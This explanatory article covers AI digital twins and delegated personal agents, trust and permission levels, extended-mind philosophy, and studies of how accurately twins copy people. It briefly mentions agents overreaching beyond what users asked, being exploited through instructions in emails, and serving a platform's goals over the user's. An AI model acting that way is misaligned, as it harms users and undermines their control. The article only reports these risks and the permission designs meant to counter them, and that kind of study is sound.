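# Digital selves, AI agents and calibrated trust

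## What are a digital self, a delegated agent and partial trust?

A digital self is any lasting digital representation of a person. Examples include a customer record at a bank, a character in an online game, a chatbot that answers questions the way its owner would, and software that writes letters and pays bills in its owner's name. The last two became practical with large language models, programs that learn to write fluently by training on enormous amounts of text. They can imitate a particular person's way of speaking or work through that person's inbox. People who use these systems, and people who get messages from them, have to decide how much to trust them.

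A delegated agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The words "agent" and "principal" come from law and economics, where the agent was a human, such as a broker who sold shares for a client.

An invented example helps distinguish the terms. Ruth runs a small catering business from her kitchen. Her AI agent reads her email, drafts replies to customers and suppliers, and can spend money from her card. She is happy for it to sort the inbox alone, but not to accept a wedding for two hundred guests or buy a commercial oven because a supplier's email called it a bargain.

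### From models of machines to models of people

*Talking to an AI Mirror* (Shirvani, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "digital twin" to industrial engineering, where it meant a virtual counterpart of a real thing, useful mainly for making complex control systems run well. For example, the operator of a water plant could try a new setting on a model of a pump before risking it on the pump itself.

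Other fields then borrowed the phrase and changed its meaning. In health care, a patient's twin uses biological data and symptoms to help doctors spot illness and choose a treatment. It models the patient's body and isn't expected to hold a conversation. In marketing, as Shirvani and colleagues recount, Truby and Brown described a "human digital thought clone", which uses customer data to reproduce how a consumer thinks and decides so that a seller can make more money. A twin of a person therefore need not serve that person's interests.

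In the context of trust in AI, a digital twin is an AI model that has data about one person and answers or behaves as that person would. Many people call this an "AI clone." Developers mainly make one either by training a language model further on the person's writing, which changes the model itself, or by putting the person's data into the prompt, the text that the model processes before it answers. The second method leaves the model unchanged and doesn't require a laboratory. Michelle Huang, for example, used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and her childhood journals to talk with a version of her younger self.

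Whoever builds an AI clone must choose which of a person's traits to copy, as Shirvani and colleagues did when they built their clones for mental health support. Each participant first chatted with a bot that played a friend in need. The researchers used the record of how the participant had comforted this friend to instruct a second chatbot, which then comforted the participant in the role of his or her future self. One version of the clone copied the participant's tone and choice of words, and another also copied the participant's way of giving support. The first could sound like the participant while offering advice the participant would never give. Both still count as clones under the definition the researchers take from Lee and colleagues, which requires a clone to replicate only certain traits or behaviours of a person.

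The word "twin" fits a pump better than a person. An engineer can fit a pump with sensors and knows the physics that governs it, but nobody has equations for Ruth. A model with a few hundred of her emails has to fill the gaps with patterns from other people's writing, and it writes in the same confident first person whether it has good evidence or none. Experiments are needed to show how often its guesses are right, and we shouldn't assume they are because the model is called a "twin".

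### Profile, avatar, twin and agent

Four kinds of thing tend to get mixed up in discussions of digital selves, partly because companies sell them in similar language.

| | What it is | Ruth's version | Does it imitate her? | Does it act for her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data profile | A store of facts about a person | A wholesaler's record of everything she has bought | No | No |
| Avatar | A picture, figure or voice that stands for a person on screen | The cartoon face she uses on video calls | Her looks at most | No, she steers it herself |
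| Digital twin | An AI model that uses one person's data to answer as that person would | A chatbot with ten years of her emails, which predicts whether she would take a job | Yes | Not by itself |
| Delegated agent | An AI system that takes actions on a person's behalf | The system that sorts her inbox and orders her flour | Only if the task calls for it | Yes |

The line between twin and agent is the hardest to draw. An agent can book Ruth a train without information about how she talks, while a twin that fills in a questionnaire as Ruth may be unable to book anything. But some products are both. Shirvani and colleagues mention services such as personal.ai that offer to clone users so that the clone can do real tasks in their place.

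Advertising further blurs the line between a digital self and a delegated agent. OpenAI sells agents under the name Dots, and *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes the company's description of a dot as "an extension of you". (Reynar writes for a company with a rival product, though the quotation is OpenAI's own.) The phrase suggests a digital self, but a dot mostly does delegated work. OpenAI is also trying out specialist dots for companies, each with its own identity, credentials and a defined job such as handling invoices. The principal for these dots is a firm, so there is no individual for them to resemble.

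A personal agent can imitate its user in one task and not in another. OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses, so that a user can copy one into a thread and have it find a time for a meeting. A dot that writes from its own address isn't imitating anyone. But if Ruth's agent drafts a reply in her style and the reply goes out from her address, the agent is imitating her in that email, and the customer may have no way to tell.

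The distinction matters because a twin fails when it is unlike the person, while an agent fails when it does something the person did not want. A common failure of agents is overreach, which means acting outside what the user asked for. Ruth's agent might be very good at buying flour even if it is nothing like her. Evidence that an AI can predict someone's survey answers is therefore little help in deciding whether to give it a credit card.

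### The agents on sale in late 2026

Ruth is invented, but she could sign up for something close to her agent today. Meta launched one called Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, says Muse can send emails, sell a car and book travel on a person's behalf. It adds that Meta went ahead despite worries inside the company about how the technology handled its access to sensitive personal data. Just before the launch, Gangwar's *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (2026) reported that Muse would manage users' email and track the spending on their bank accounts.

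OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, so it keeps working after the user closes the app. At launch, it could connect to more than 4,000 other apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). The user sets a goal, connects the apps needed, and defines what the dot may do on its own. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives household examples. In one, a dot notices an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, it finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

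The dot needs access to do any of this. To catch the cheaper television, for example, it must be able to read the inbox that holds the receipt. With the user's permission, it can also fill in website passwords from a password manager, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2 December 2026). To pay, it uses ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in the United States in November. The wallet replaces the card number with a payment token, so the dot never holds the card details. According to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint.

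Figures for how many people use these agents can be misleading. The closest one for Dots is the 1.2 billion weekly users cited in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), but that counts all ChatGPT users, at a time when a personal dot generally required a Pro subscription at $100 a month or more. Price no longer keeps many people out, since OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 plan worldwide on 2 December and Muse is free where Meta offers it.

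### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Everyday speech uses "trust" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion about AI comes from sliding between them.

Trust is an attitude in which someone expects a person or system to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. For example, parents trust a new babysitter when they leave their toddler with the babysitter and expect the evening to go well. If nothing could go wrong, they would not need to trust the babysitter.

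Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice or letting it act. A driver who follows a satnav's directions is relying on it, whatever they think of it.

Trustworthiness is how far a person or system deserves trust for a given task, regardless of the user's opinion. A kitchen scale that weighs flour to the gram is trustworthy for baking even if the cook suspects it is broken, but it is not trustworthy for weighing a suitcase.

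Trust and reliance often occur separately. A lost driver with no map may rely on a satnav that has already been wrong twice, despite trusting it very little. Ruth may trust her agent to write excellent emails but still answer her oldest customer herself. So it matters which one a study or a company has measured. A questionnaire about confidence in AI measures trust, and a log of how often users press "approve" measures reliance. Neither can establish whether the agent deserved that trust or reliance, which requires checking its work against what the user wanted. Researchers call a person's trust calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness for the task at hand.

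In October 2026, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz told a reporter for CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love to have an agent take over some of his administrative work. But he does not trust Muse, Dots or any other agent on the market with his email, bank details or health records, so he does not rely on them for jobs that need such access. His reasons are that someone could take advantage of the agent, or that the agent could go beyond what its user told it to do. These are claims about the agent's trustworthiness, and whether they are true could depend on the task.

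### Partial trust

Partial trust is trust limited by task, stakes or conditions, such as letting an agent draft a message but not send it. Researchers use other terms, such as graded trust (which comes in degrees), situational trust (which varies with the circumstances) or bounded trust (which holds only within set limits). "Partial trust" is a working term for what those ideas have in common.

Software companies have turned it into a settings menu. In OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the company describes four levels of permission for the apps that a user connects:

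- **Always ask.** ChatGPT asks before it reads anything from the app or changes anything in it.
- **Allow read actions.** ChatGPT reads without asking, but asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions.** Low-risk actions go ahead automatically. Riskier ones may need the user's confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them.
- **Allow all actions.** ChatGPT does whatever the app supports with no further prompts. OpenAI attaches a warning to this level and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu, though it may appear for a single app.

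A user can set each connected account separately, so Ruth could choose the second level for her business inbox and the first for her personal one. These settings determine how much she relies on the agent. Her trust is the judgement that leads her to choose them, and she may choose badly, relying on the agent too much or too little.

The third level requires more trust than it seems to, because the system, not Ruth, decides which actions need extra review. She has to trust those decisions as well as the work itself. OpenAI says that an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo, and gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples. Grok Bot, a rival agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, works similarly. According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, an automatic review checks each action before it happens, most actions then run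 on their own, and a few wait for the user's approval. The review takes into account what the user has asked for, but doesn't treat text from an email or a web page as a request. That rule is aimed at the sort of trouble Ruth might have with her supplier and the oven.

A ladder of this kind ranks actions, with reading at the mild end, but Kovetz's complaint starts with access. An agent that can only read Ruth's inbox still has her customers' addresses, her bank's letters and whatever her doctor sent last week. Limiting what the agent can see addresses this worry better than limiting what it can do. Bell (2026) explained in *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* that a user can set up a separate address for the agent and forward chosen messages to it, which keeps the rest of the inbox out of reach. Ruth could forward only her suppliers' invoices. But the agent could then no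 longer surprise her with something useful from a message she had forgotten about, which is a large part of what Meta and OpenAI are selling.

OpenAI sets some limits that users cannot change. A dot's user must always handle password changes, and the research that a dot does unprompted in the background uses tools that can read but not write, as Keverenge noted at the launch. Every purchase also requires a fingerprint check, though Steele reported that OpenAI's goal is to eventually give agents more control over buying.

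## Is a digital self part of the person it represents?

OpenAI calls a dot "an extension of you". If that were literally true, breaking into Ruth's agent would be more like assaulting her than burgling her, and asking her to approve its every move would make as little sense as asking her to approve her own memories. If the phrase is only advertising, she should treat the agent as a contractor with unusually good access to her life.

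Philosophers were debating extensions of the self long before digital selves were available. They have mostly asked whether an outside thing that someone uses can become part of that person, which is the natural question to ask about a delegated agent. A digital twin also raises the separate question of whether a good enough copy of a person would be that person.

### Possessions and the extended self

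*Extended Self in a Digital World* (Belk, 2013) updates an idea that Belk introduced to consumer research in his 1988 article "Possessions and the Extended Self". He argued that people regard what they own as part of who they are. Burglary victims, for example, often speak of violation as well as financial loss. He also argued that people are more likely to experience an object as part of themselves when they control it. The update covers avatars, memories that people now keep on devices, and possessions that have lost their physical form, such as photographs and music collections.

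*Belk's (1988) "Possessions and the extended self" Revisited* recounts that the original article drew a critical comment from Cohen in 1989 and set off a dispute among marketing scholars about what kind of research their field should do.

Belk's idea is about how people relate to their things. If Ruth feels that her twin is part of her, then in this sense it is. But her feeling is a poor guide to what the twin does for her. A widower may feel that his wedding ring is more a part of him than his pacemaker. The point about control is also a reason to doubt that an agent is part of Ruth, because she steers her cartoon avatar herself but would use an agent so that she doesn't have to steer it.

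### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the bolder claim that some things outside the skull are part of a person's mind, whatever that person feels about them. Their first example was Tetris, a computer game in which players rotate falling shapes to fit gaps in a wall. Rotating a shape in one's head takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen takes about three tenths of a second, including the time to select the button. Players often rotate a shape on the screen just to find out whether it will fit. If a brain implant performed the same rotation, it would seem natural to call that thinking, and Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason not to call it thinking when it happens on a screen.

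In their best-known example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga clearly believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her. They add a Twin Otto, whose notebook lists the address as 51st Street. He walks to the wrong place because he has a false belief, even though he is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards.

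Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers picked out four features of Otto's case:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life. When its contents would be relevant, he rarely acts without looking.
2. He can get at the information directly and easily.
3. When he retrieves it, he endorses it automatically.
4. He consciously endorsed it at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

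They called the fourth arguable, since a person might acquire a belief subliminally or through tampering with memory. They also allowed that another person, such as a secretary or an accountant, might fill the notebook's role and partly hold someone's beliefs, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. Interfering with someone's surroundings, they noted, could therefore sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

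### An agent and a twin against the four conditions

Suppose Ruth's agent keeps a list of her customers' food allergies. She dictated the entries, looks at the list whenever she plans a menu, and relies on it without double-checking. The list is very close to Otto's notebook. If Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, then Ruth believes that one of her regulars can't eat walnuts, even when she couldn't recall it without the list.

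Now suppose the agent adds an allergy that it found in an email Ruth never opened. She has never endorsed that entry, so it fails the fourth condition. Whether she believes it before she looks depends on how much that condition should count. Clark and Chalmers expected borderline cases and accepted that some may have no definite answer.

Much of what an agent does couldn't count as part of a person's thinking. Clark and Chalmers contrast rotating a Tetris shape, which counts as thinking because it helps the player work something out, with pouring cement into a hole in a dam, which people do because they want the hole filled. Ordering flour is like pouring the cement, because the agent does it to get the flour.

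The third condition, automatic endorsement, is the hardest to meet. Otto believes the address as soon as he looks it up, but when Ruth's agent drafts a reply to a customer, Ruth, if she is sensible, reads it and corrects the price before approving it. An approval screen exists to prevent automatic endorsement, so the more carefully someone checks an agent's work, the weaker the case for calling the agent part of that person's mind. Of ChatGPT's permission levels, "Allow all actions" fits the extended mind best, and it is the one that carries OpenAI's warning.

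A twin meets the conditions less well than an agent does. Say Ruth asks the chatbot built from her emails whether she would enjoy running a restaurant. The chatbot composes a new answer, so she can't have endorsed it in the past, even though she wrote the emails behind it. She also doesn't rely on the twin as constantly as Otto relies on his notebook, because he has lost the use of his memory and she can still consult her own wishes. If the twin says yes and she feels dismayed, she will trust her own reaction. Somebody who deferred to a twin every time would come much closer to meeting the conditions, but that would be worrying, because the twin's mistakes would become that person's beliefs, just as the mistaken address on 51st Street became Twin Otto's.

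### The coupling objection

Many philosophers think the argument goes wrong before it reaches the conditions. In "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", a chapter in Menary's (2010) collection *The Extended Mind*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that it is a mistake to infer that something is part of a mind because it is connected to one. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. Their example is a pencil coupled to a mathematician. The pencil can be indispensable to a calculation without doing any of the calculating.

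Clark and Chalmers can reply that they never relied on connection alone. The notebook counts because of the role it plays, and the conditions exist to keep pencils out. Adams and Aizawa then deny that the roles match. Ink on paper means "53rd Street" only because people have agreed to read it that way, whereas thoughts, they argue, have meaning that doesn't depend on any such convention. It isn't obvious on which side of that line a language model falls. But settling the matter wouldn't do much for the idea that the agent is part of Ruth. If the model's internal states mean nothing on their own, they fail Adams and Aizawa's test. If they do mean something, the agent starts to look like a second mind, more an employee than a memory. (Clark and Chalmers would not be troubled by this, having already let in the secretary.)

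The dispute over Otto remains open, but the objection defeats the version of the claim made in advertising however that dispute is settled. An agent's access to Ruth's inbox, her calendar and several thousand apps makes it thoroughly coupled to her, but doesn't show that it is part of her.

### Part of the self, but only partly trusted

If trust means expecting good results from something risky, people can trust a thing and still inspect it. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes another form of trust, which people can have in objects as well as in other people. Trusting something in this sense means having "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do what it is trusted to do. A novice climber who keeps testing the rope relies on it but doesn't yet trust it, while an experienced climber has stopped thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the rock.

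On Nguyen's account, people use this attitude to make outside things part of their own agency, meaning their capacity to think and act. They treat a phone calendar much as they treat memory, and act on its entries. He argues that this explains why people feel something like betrayal when certain objects fail. A collapsing bookshelf is annoying, but a car whose steering suddenly fails is worse because the driver had been treating the car almost as a limb.

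Nguyen's account allows partial trust in something that is part of oneself, although its title may give the opposite impression. The attitude is a disposition, so it comes in degrees and survives an occasional doubt. It also applies to particular functions, so a patient can trust a doctor about medicine without trusting the same doctor to play jazz. A person can even trust something while doubting its reliability in general. Nguyen imagines Esi, who researches how unreliable memory is and accepts that her own is unreliable too. She still trusts her memory as long as she acts on what she remembers about breakfast or her next appointment without stopping to question it.

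So something can be part of a person even if they trust it only partly, as long as they trust it with some tasks and not others. Ruth might let her agent sort her inbox without checking its work, but read every message it writes before it goes out. In Nguyen's terms, she has integrated the agent for sorting but not for writing. She can't check every output of a task and also have the agent be part of her for that task. Her own memory works the same way if she relies on it for faces but writes down every phone number.

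Nguyen's argument requires only that people integrate tools into the way they think and act, which hardly anyone disputes, so it can hold even if the claim about Otto is wrong. His evidence comes largely from how people talk, including earthquake survivors who felt that the ground had betrayed them, and he admits that some philosophers take such talk to be only metaphor. He is also much more confident that the unquestioning attitude exists than that his detailed analysis of it is correct.

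Nguyen's worry about technology doesn't depend on those details. He and his spouse keep a shared shopping list in Google Docs, and whichever of them is at the shop buys what is on it. By adding milk to the list, his spouse directly changes what he plans to buy, and Google could do the same. A company can change how a service works without telling anyone, and doing so changes part of the agency of everyone who has stopped questioning the service. Nguyen describes building each new technology into one's life too eagerly as a new kind of gullibility.

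### An agent with someone else's interests

The company that runs Ruth's agent may gain or lose by what she buys, whereas the stationer who sold Otto his notebook had no stake in which museum he visited. Schrage argues in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, a working paper from MIT's business school, that an agent without explicit standing instructions takes on whatever objective its platform optimises, which is rarely the user's own.

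A provider's conflicting interests don't by themselves stop an agent from being part of the user. A client could still rely on an accountant for beliefs about pensions even if the accountant secretly took commission from a pension company, though it would be a terrible arrangement. But conflicting interests are a reason not to give the agent's output the automatic endorsement that would make it part of the user's mind. They are a better reason than most, because the user may have no way of noticing when those interests affect the output.

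In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou argue that a self takes shape through its dealings with people, places and tools, so an assistant can change who someone is without being part of that person's mind. If Ruth's agent tells her when to leave and suggests what to reply, it becomes part of the situation in which she acts. The same is true of a human assistant, but Schiller and colleagues see an important difference. A human assistant has a position and a life of their own, while an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user. This describes the software fairly, but it leaves out the provider, which does have a position of its own.

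Even if the provider were perfectly honest and the agent did only what Ruth wanted, it would still be unclear which Ruth the agent should serve. In a 1978 article on "egonomics", the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a person is more like several decision-makers than one. These selves take turns in the same body and try to outmanoeuvre each other, as when one hides the cigarettes and another goes looking for them. Schrage adds the agent to this contest. An agent can be faithful and still serve the wrong self, because by default it follows whichever self is typing.

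Schrage gives the example of a finance chief who tells an agent to flag any supplier's contract that renews at an increase of more than 5%, then at eleven at night orders it to push one through. In Schrage's design, the agent records the conflict and shows it to the user instead of obeying or refusing. The 5% rule comes from a charter, a set of standing instructions that the user wrote earlier. Schrage thinks the charter deserves its authority because the user wrote it after reflection and at a distance from temptation. But the earlier self isn't always right, because the finance chief may have learned something shortly before giving the new order. Schrage's sample charter allows for this by having the agent ask what has changed, such as an assumption or a constraint, instead of just asking for confirmation.

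The paper reports no trial of these ideas, and Schrage concedes that it uses the vocabulary of game theory without the mathematics. He also takes seriously the complaint that constantly asking which self is in charge could wear people out and spoil much of what they do without thinking. One question from the agent would be worthwhile if a tired caterer was about to accept a wedding for two hundred guests late at night, but not if the caterer was buying a bag of flour.

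Schrage also worries about agents that fit their users too well. An agent tuned to what someone wanted last year works from a snapshot of that person, which is what a digital twin is by design. If the agent makes enough of the person's decisions, it may keep them from changing.

### Could a copy be the person?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans every cell of a traveller on Earth, destroys the body, and builds an exact replica on Mars. The replica remembers the traveller's childhood and continues the traveller's plans. In another version, the scan leaves the traveller alive but with a damaged heart that is likely to fail within days. The traveller can talk to the replica over an intercom, so they are two different people, however alike they are.

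Parfit concluded from cases like these that psychological continuity, not identity, is what matters in survival. This continuity consists of overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and traits, which link someone today with the same person decades ago. Identity also requires that the chain not branch, because two replicas can't both be identical to the original without being identical to each other. But whether a second replica exists somewhere seems too trivial to determine whether one survives. Parfit therefore thought that destruction followed by replication was about as good as ordinary survival.

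A twin made while Ruth is alive is a branch, so on Parfit's view it can't be her. Her death would remove that obstacle but leave a larger one, because a few hundred emails hold far less of her than a scan of every cell would. They contain only what she chose to tell suppliers and friends. The chatbot can report that she once dropped a wedding cake because she described it in an email, but it has no memory of the event itself. Parfit would not have objected to the method of copying, since he thought that any reliable cause of continuity would do, and arguably any cause at all, but this method copies very little. Since the connections that make up continuity come in degrees, a follower of Parfit could say that the twin preserves a little of what matters in Ruth's survival. Even that claim is too generous if a model has no experiences, because then the twin is not someone in whom Ruth could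 survive.

In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman asked what makes an action or trait truly someone's own. She thought philosophers had wrongly focused on a different question, which was when a person at one time is the same as a person at another. Her answer was that people constitute themselves by understanding their lives as an unfolding story. They can leave most of the story unspoken, but they must be able to explain parts of it when asked, and it must fit the basic facts that other people recognise.

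A twin can tell Ruth's story on request, perhaps more fluently than she can. But if the twin tells it as its own, the story doesn't fit the facts, because the twin never worked in her kitchen. Schechtman's view more readily allows delegated acts to count as Ruth's. A letter that an agent drafted can become hers if she adopts it and stands by it as something she did. By the same test, if she told the agent to place an order, she can't leave that order out of her story merely because it turned out badly.

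In *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates*, Danaher and Nyholm (2024) discuss partial duplicates, which already exist, recreate some attributes of a real person and can act at least partly without supervision. They leave aside whether a complete copy is possible. They observe that a partial duplicate's close tie to the original is sometimes an advantage and sometimes a nuisance. Social media stars such as Caryn Marjorie have released chatbot versions of themselves and can earn money from conversations in which they take no part, but they can't enjoy a joke that a fan tells the chatbot. Someone who uses a duplicate to get out of a boring or dangerous job, however, wants that separation, because there would be no point in sending the duplicate if they still experienced the tedium themselves.

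Danaher and Nyholm think that the risks of digital duplicates are significant and hard to mitigate. Nyholm has since co-written *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a duplicate is a tool for a particular context, such as medicine, teaching or mourning, and that people should judge it by the standards of that context. A professor's duplicate that answers students' questions well enough might be useless for deciding whether the professor would want surgery.

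## How accurately can an AI copy a particular person?

Nobody has built anything close to Parfit's perfect replica, so researchers measure how accurate the imperfect copies are, usually by putting the same questions to a person and to the person's AI twin and comparing the answers. Twins looked very accurate in the first large tests and much less accurate in later ones, partly because the questions were harder, but largely because researchers had changed how they scored the answers.

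### How developers build a twin

A developer has to choose material about a person and a way to get it into the model. Researchers have mostly tested twins built from interviews, survey answers or old messages.

The simplest method is to put all the material in the prompt. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To get an answer from someone's twin, the researchers gave a language model the whole transcript and told it to imitate that person. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), they also had a language model take notes on each transcript from the perspective of experts such as an economist or a social psychologist,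 and added these notes to the twin's material. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) instead asked 2,058 participants 500 survey questions each, on topics including personality, money and reasoning, and put most of the answers in the prompt.

Ten years of messages would make a very long prompt. With retrieval, software searches the messages for passages that seem relevant to the current conversation and adds only those to the prompt. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of its lead author, built from an archive of 434,085 messages that he and his correspondents exchanged between 2013 and 2024. Whenever someone wrote to the twin, the software fetched the 50 stretches of old conversation that most resembled the current one and added them to a prompt that already contained an autobiography, his personality-test scores and a description of his writing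 style.

Fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, has had mixed results. When Toubia and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 of their participants, it was slightly less accurate than the same model with the answers in its prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues describe another project, the Individual Turing Test, in which fine-tuning captured a person's everyday chat style better, while retrieval did better on the person's opinions and preferences. This may be because a habit such as never using capital letters shows up in thousands of messages, while someone's opinion of camping may appear in only one.

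Giving an AI more material about a person makes its copy more accurate, but the gains can be small. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview in a later round of tests, accuracy on a large survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) tested 60 ways of building twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, and found that each extra batch of answers eventually helped less. A person's raw answers also made a more accurate twin than a written summary did, at least when all the material was used.

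### The first large tests

Someone who strongly supports a policy today may only somewhat support it in two weeks, so it would be unfair to expect a twin to match a person's answers more closely than the person does. Researchers therefore use test-retest consistency, meaning how closely people reproduce their own earlier answers, as the ceiling for a twin's accuracy.

Park and colleagues had their participants take the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. The survey is an American questionnaire on subjects such as public policy, gender roles and religion. Participants gave the same answer 81.25% of the time, and their twins matched the first set of answers 68.85% of the time. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the headline result, that the twins were about 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. Twins that had only a participant's age, gender, race and political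 ideology scored 71% on the same measure, so the interviews helped with opinions. But the interviews made no significant difference to the size of the twins' errors in economic games, where participants made choices such as how much money to share with a stranger.

Joon Sung Park, the lead researcher, compared the twins to a good friend who can guess how someone would answer. He also thought a twin should belong to the person it portrays. Stanford HAI reports that participants could see what researchers did with their twins and could withdraw them.

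Toubia and colleagues got a slightly higher figure. They held back each participant's answers to 88 questions and had that person's twin predict them. The questions came from classic experiments on human judgement and a study of what people would buy at various prices. The twins scored 71.72%, with partial credit for near misses. The participants scored 81.72% when they answered the same questions again weeks later, so the twins were 88% as accurate as the participants themselves.

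The twins' score is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers scored 59.17%, which is 72% of the ceiling set by the participants' own consistency. The twins covered a little over half the distance between guessing and that ceiling.

Some of the twins' mistakes came from knowing too much. In one classic experiment, people who first see a high number give higher estimates of an unrelated quantity. When that quantity was the number of African countries in the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the right answer, 54. The twins also favored medicine much more than the people they copied. About 45% of participants, but only 4% of twins, refused an imaginary vaccine that had a 5% chance of killing them but prevented a flu that killed 10% of the people who caught it.

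In the journal version, *Database Report* (2025), the researchers suggested treating these results as a lower bound, since others would look for better ways to build twins. They also made the data public so others could check the results.

### Why a high accuracy can mislead

The usual accuracy score takes the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, divides it by the largest gap the scale allows, and subtracts the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, the largest possible gap is 6.

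Suppose five of Ruth's customers rate her lemon tart 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 7, and each customer's twin answers 5. Three twins are right and two are off by one point, so the average error is 0.4 points. Dividing by 6 gives 0.07, so the accuracy is 0.93. But anyone could get that score by guessing 5 for every customer, and Ruth couldn't use the twins' answers to find out which customer was disappointed.

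To find that out, she needs a high correlation between the customers' answers and the twins'. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and it is high when the twins of people who gave higher ratings also give higher ratings. The twins that all answer 5 have no correlation with their customers, because the twins' answers never vary. Suppose instead that the twins answer 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Each answer is two points too low, which lowers the accuracy to 0.67, but the twins put the customers in the right order, so the correlation is 1.

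Which score matters depends on what Ruth wants to do. The twins that all answer 5 are good enough for deciding whether to keep the tart on the menu, because she only needs to know roughly how much people like it. They can't help her work out which customer was unhappy so that she can ring and apologise.

### The funhouse-mirrors study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used both scores in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the people behind the Twin-2K-500 twins to join 19 further studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers registered these outcomes in advance, then asked each twin the same questions as its human counterpart. They also tested versions of the model with less information.

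| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

By accuracy, the hours that participants had spent on the original questions were almost wasted. The difference between the full twins and the ones with only demographic facts, such as age, income and political party, was too small to be statistically significant. Correlation did improve, but Peng and colleagues note that 0.197 is about as strong as the link between people's height and their intelligence. (The correlation isn't zero for a model with no personal information because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

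On one question, about feeling a lack of control, the full answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The full twins were much better at ranking people by how little control they felt, but hardly better at predicting the number each person gave.

Park and colleagues originally reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that these came from comparing each person with their twin across many questions, which is an easier test. Nearly everyone rates chocolate cake above boiled cabbage, so if a twin does the same, its answers will correlate with almost anyone's.

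The study has since appeared in *Science Advances*. It identifies five distortions:

1. Insufficient individuation. The twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they copied.
2. Stereotyping. The full twins' answers were also closer to those of the demographics-only twins than to the real person's. The press release in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* gives the example of a twin that answers as an average "woman" instead of as an individual woman.
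3. Representation bias. Twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and religious habits.
4. Ideological biases. The twins had a rosier view than people did of both human nature and technology. They were more likely to believe that people can be trusted, for example, and more willing to let an algorithm choose whom to hire.
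5. Hyper-rationality. The twins knew more than their human counterparts and reasoned better. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to get it right whether or not the person did.

Some of these errors would be hard to notice in a single conversation. If Ruth's twin is more trusting than she is, it will still sound reasonable when it recommends a new supplier.

Peng and colleagues ran most of the tests on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, but none did better overall. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

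Much of the twins' inaccuracy seems to come from the limits of the personal records they were given. The researchers gave the same records to XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, and trained it separately on up to 650 people's real answers to each new question. Even with that advantage, its predictions for people it hadn't seen had a correlation below 0.29 with their real answers. Someone's answers about their personality and finances are apparently weak evidence of whether they would share a certain article. Still, XGBoost needed about 180 people's answers to a new question to match the twins' correlation, while the twins had none.

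### Closer questions and newer models

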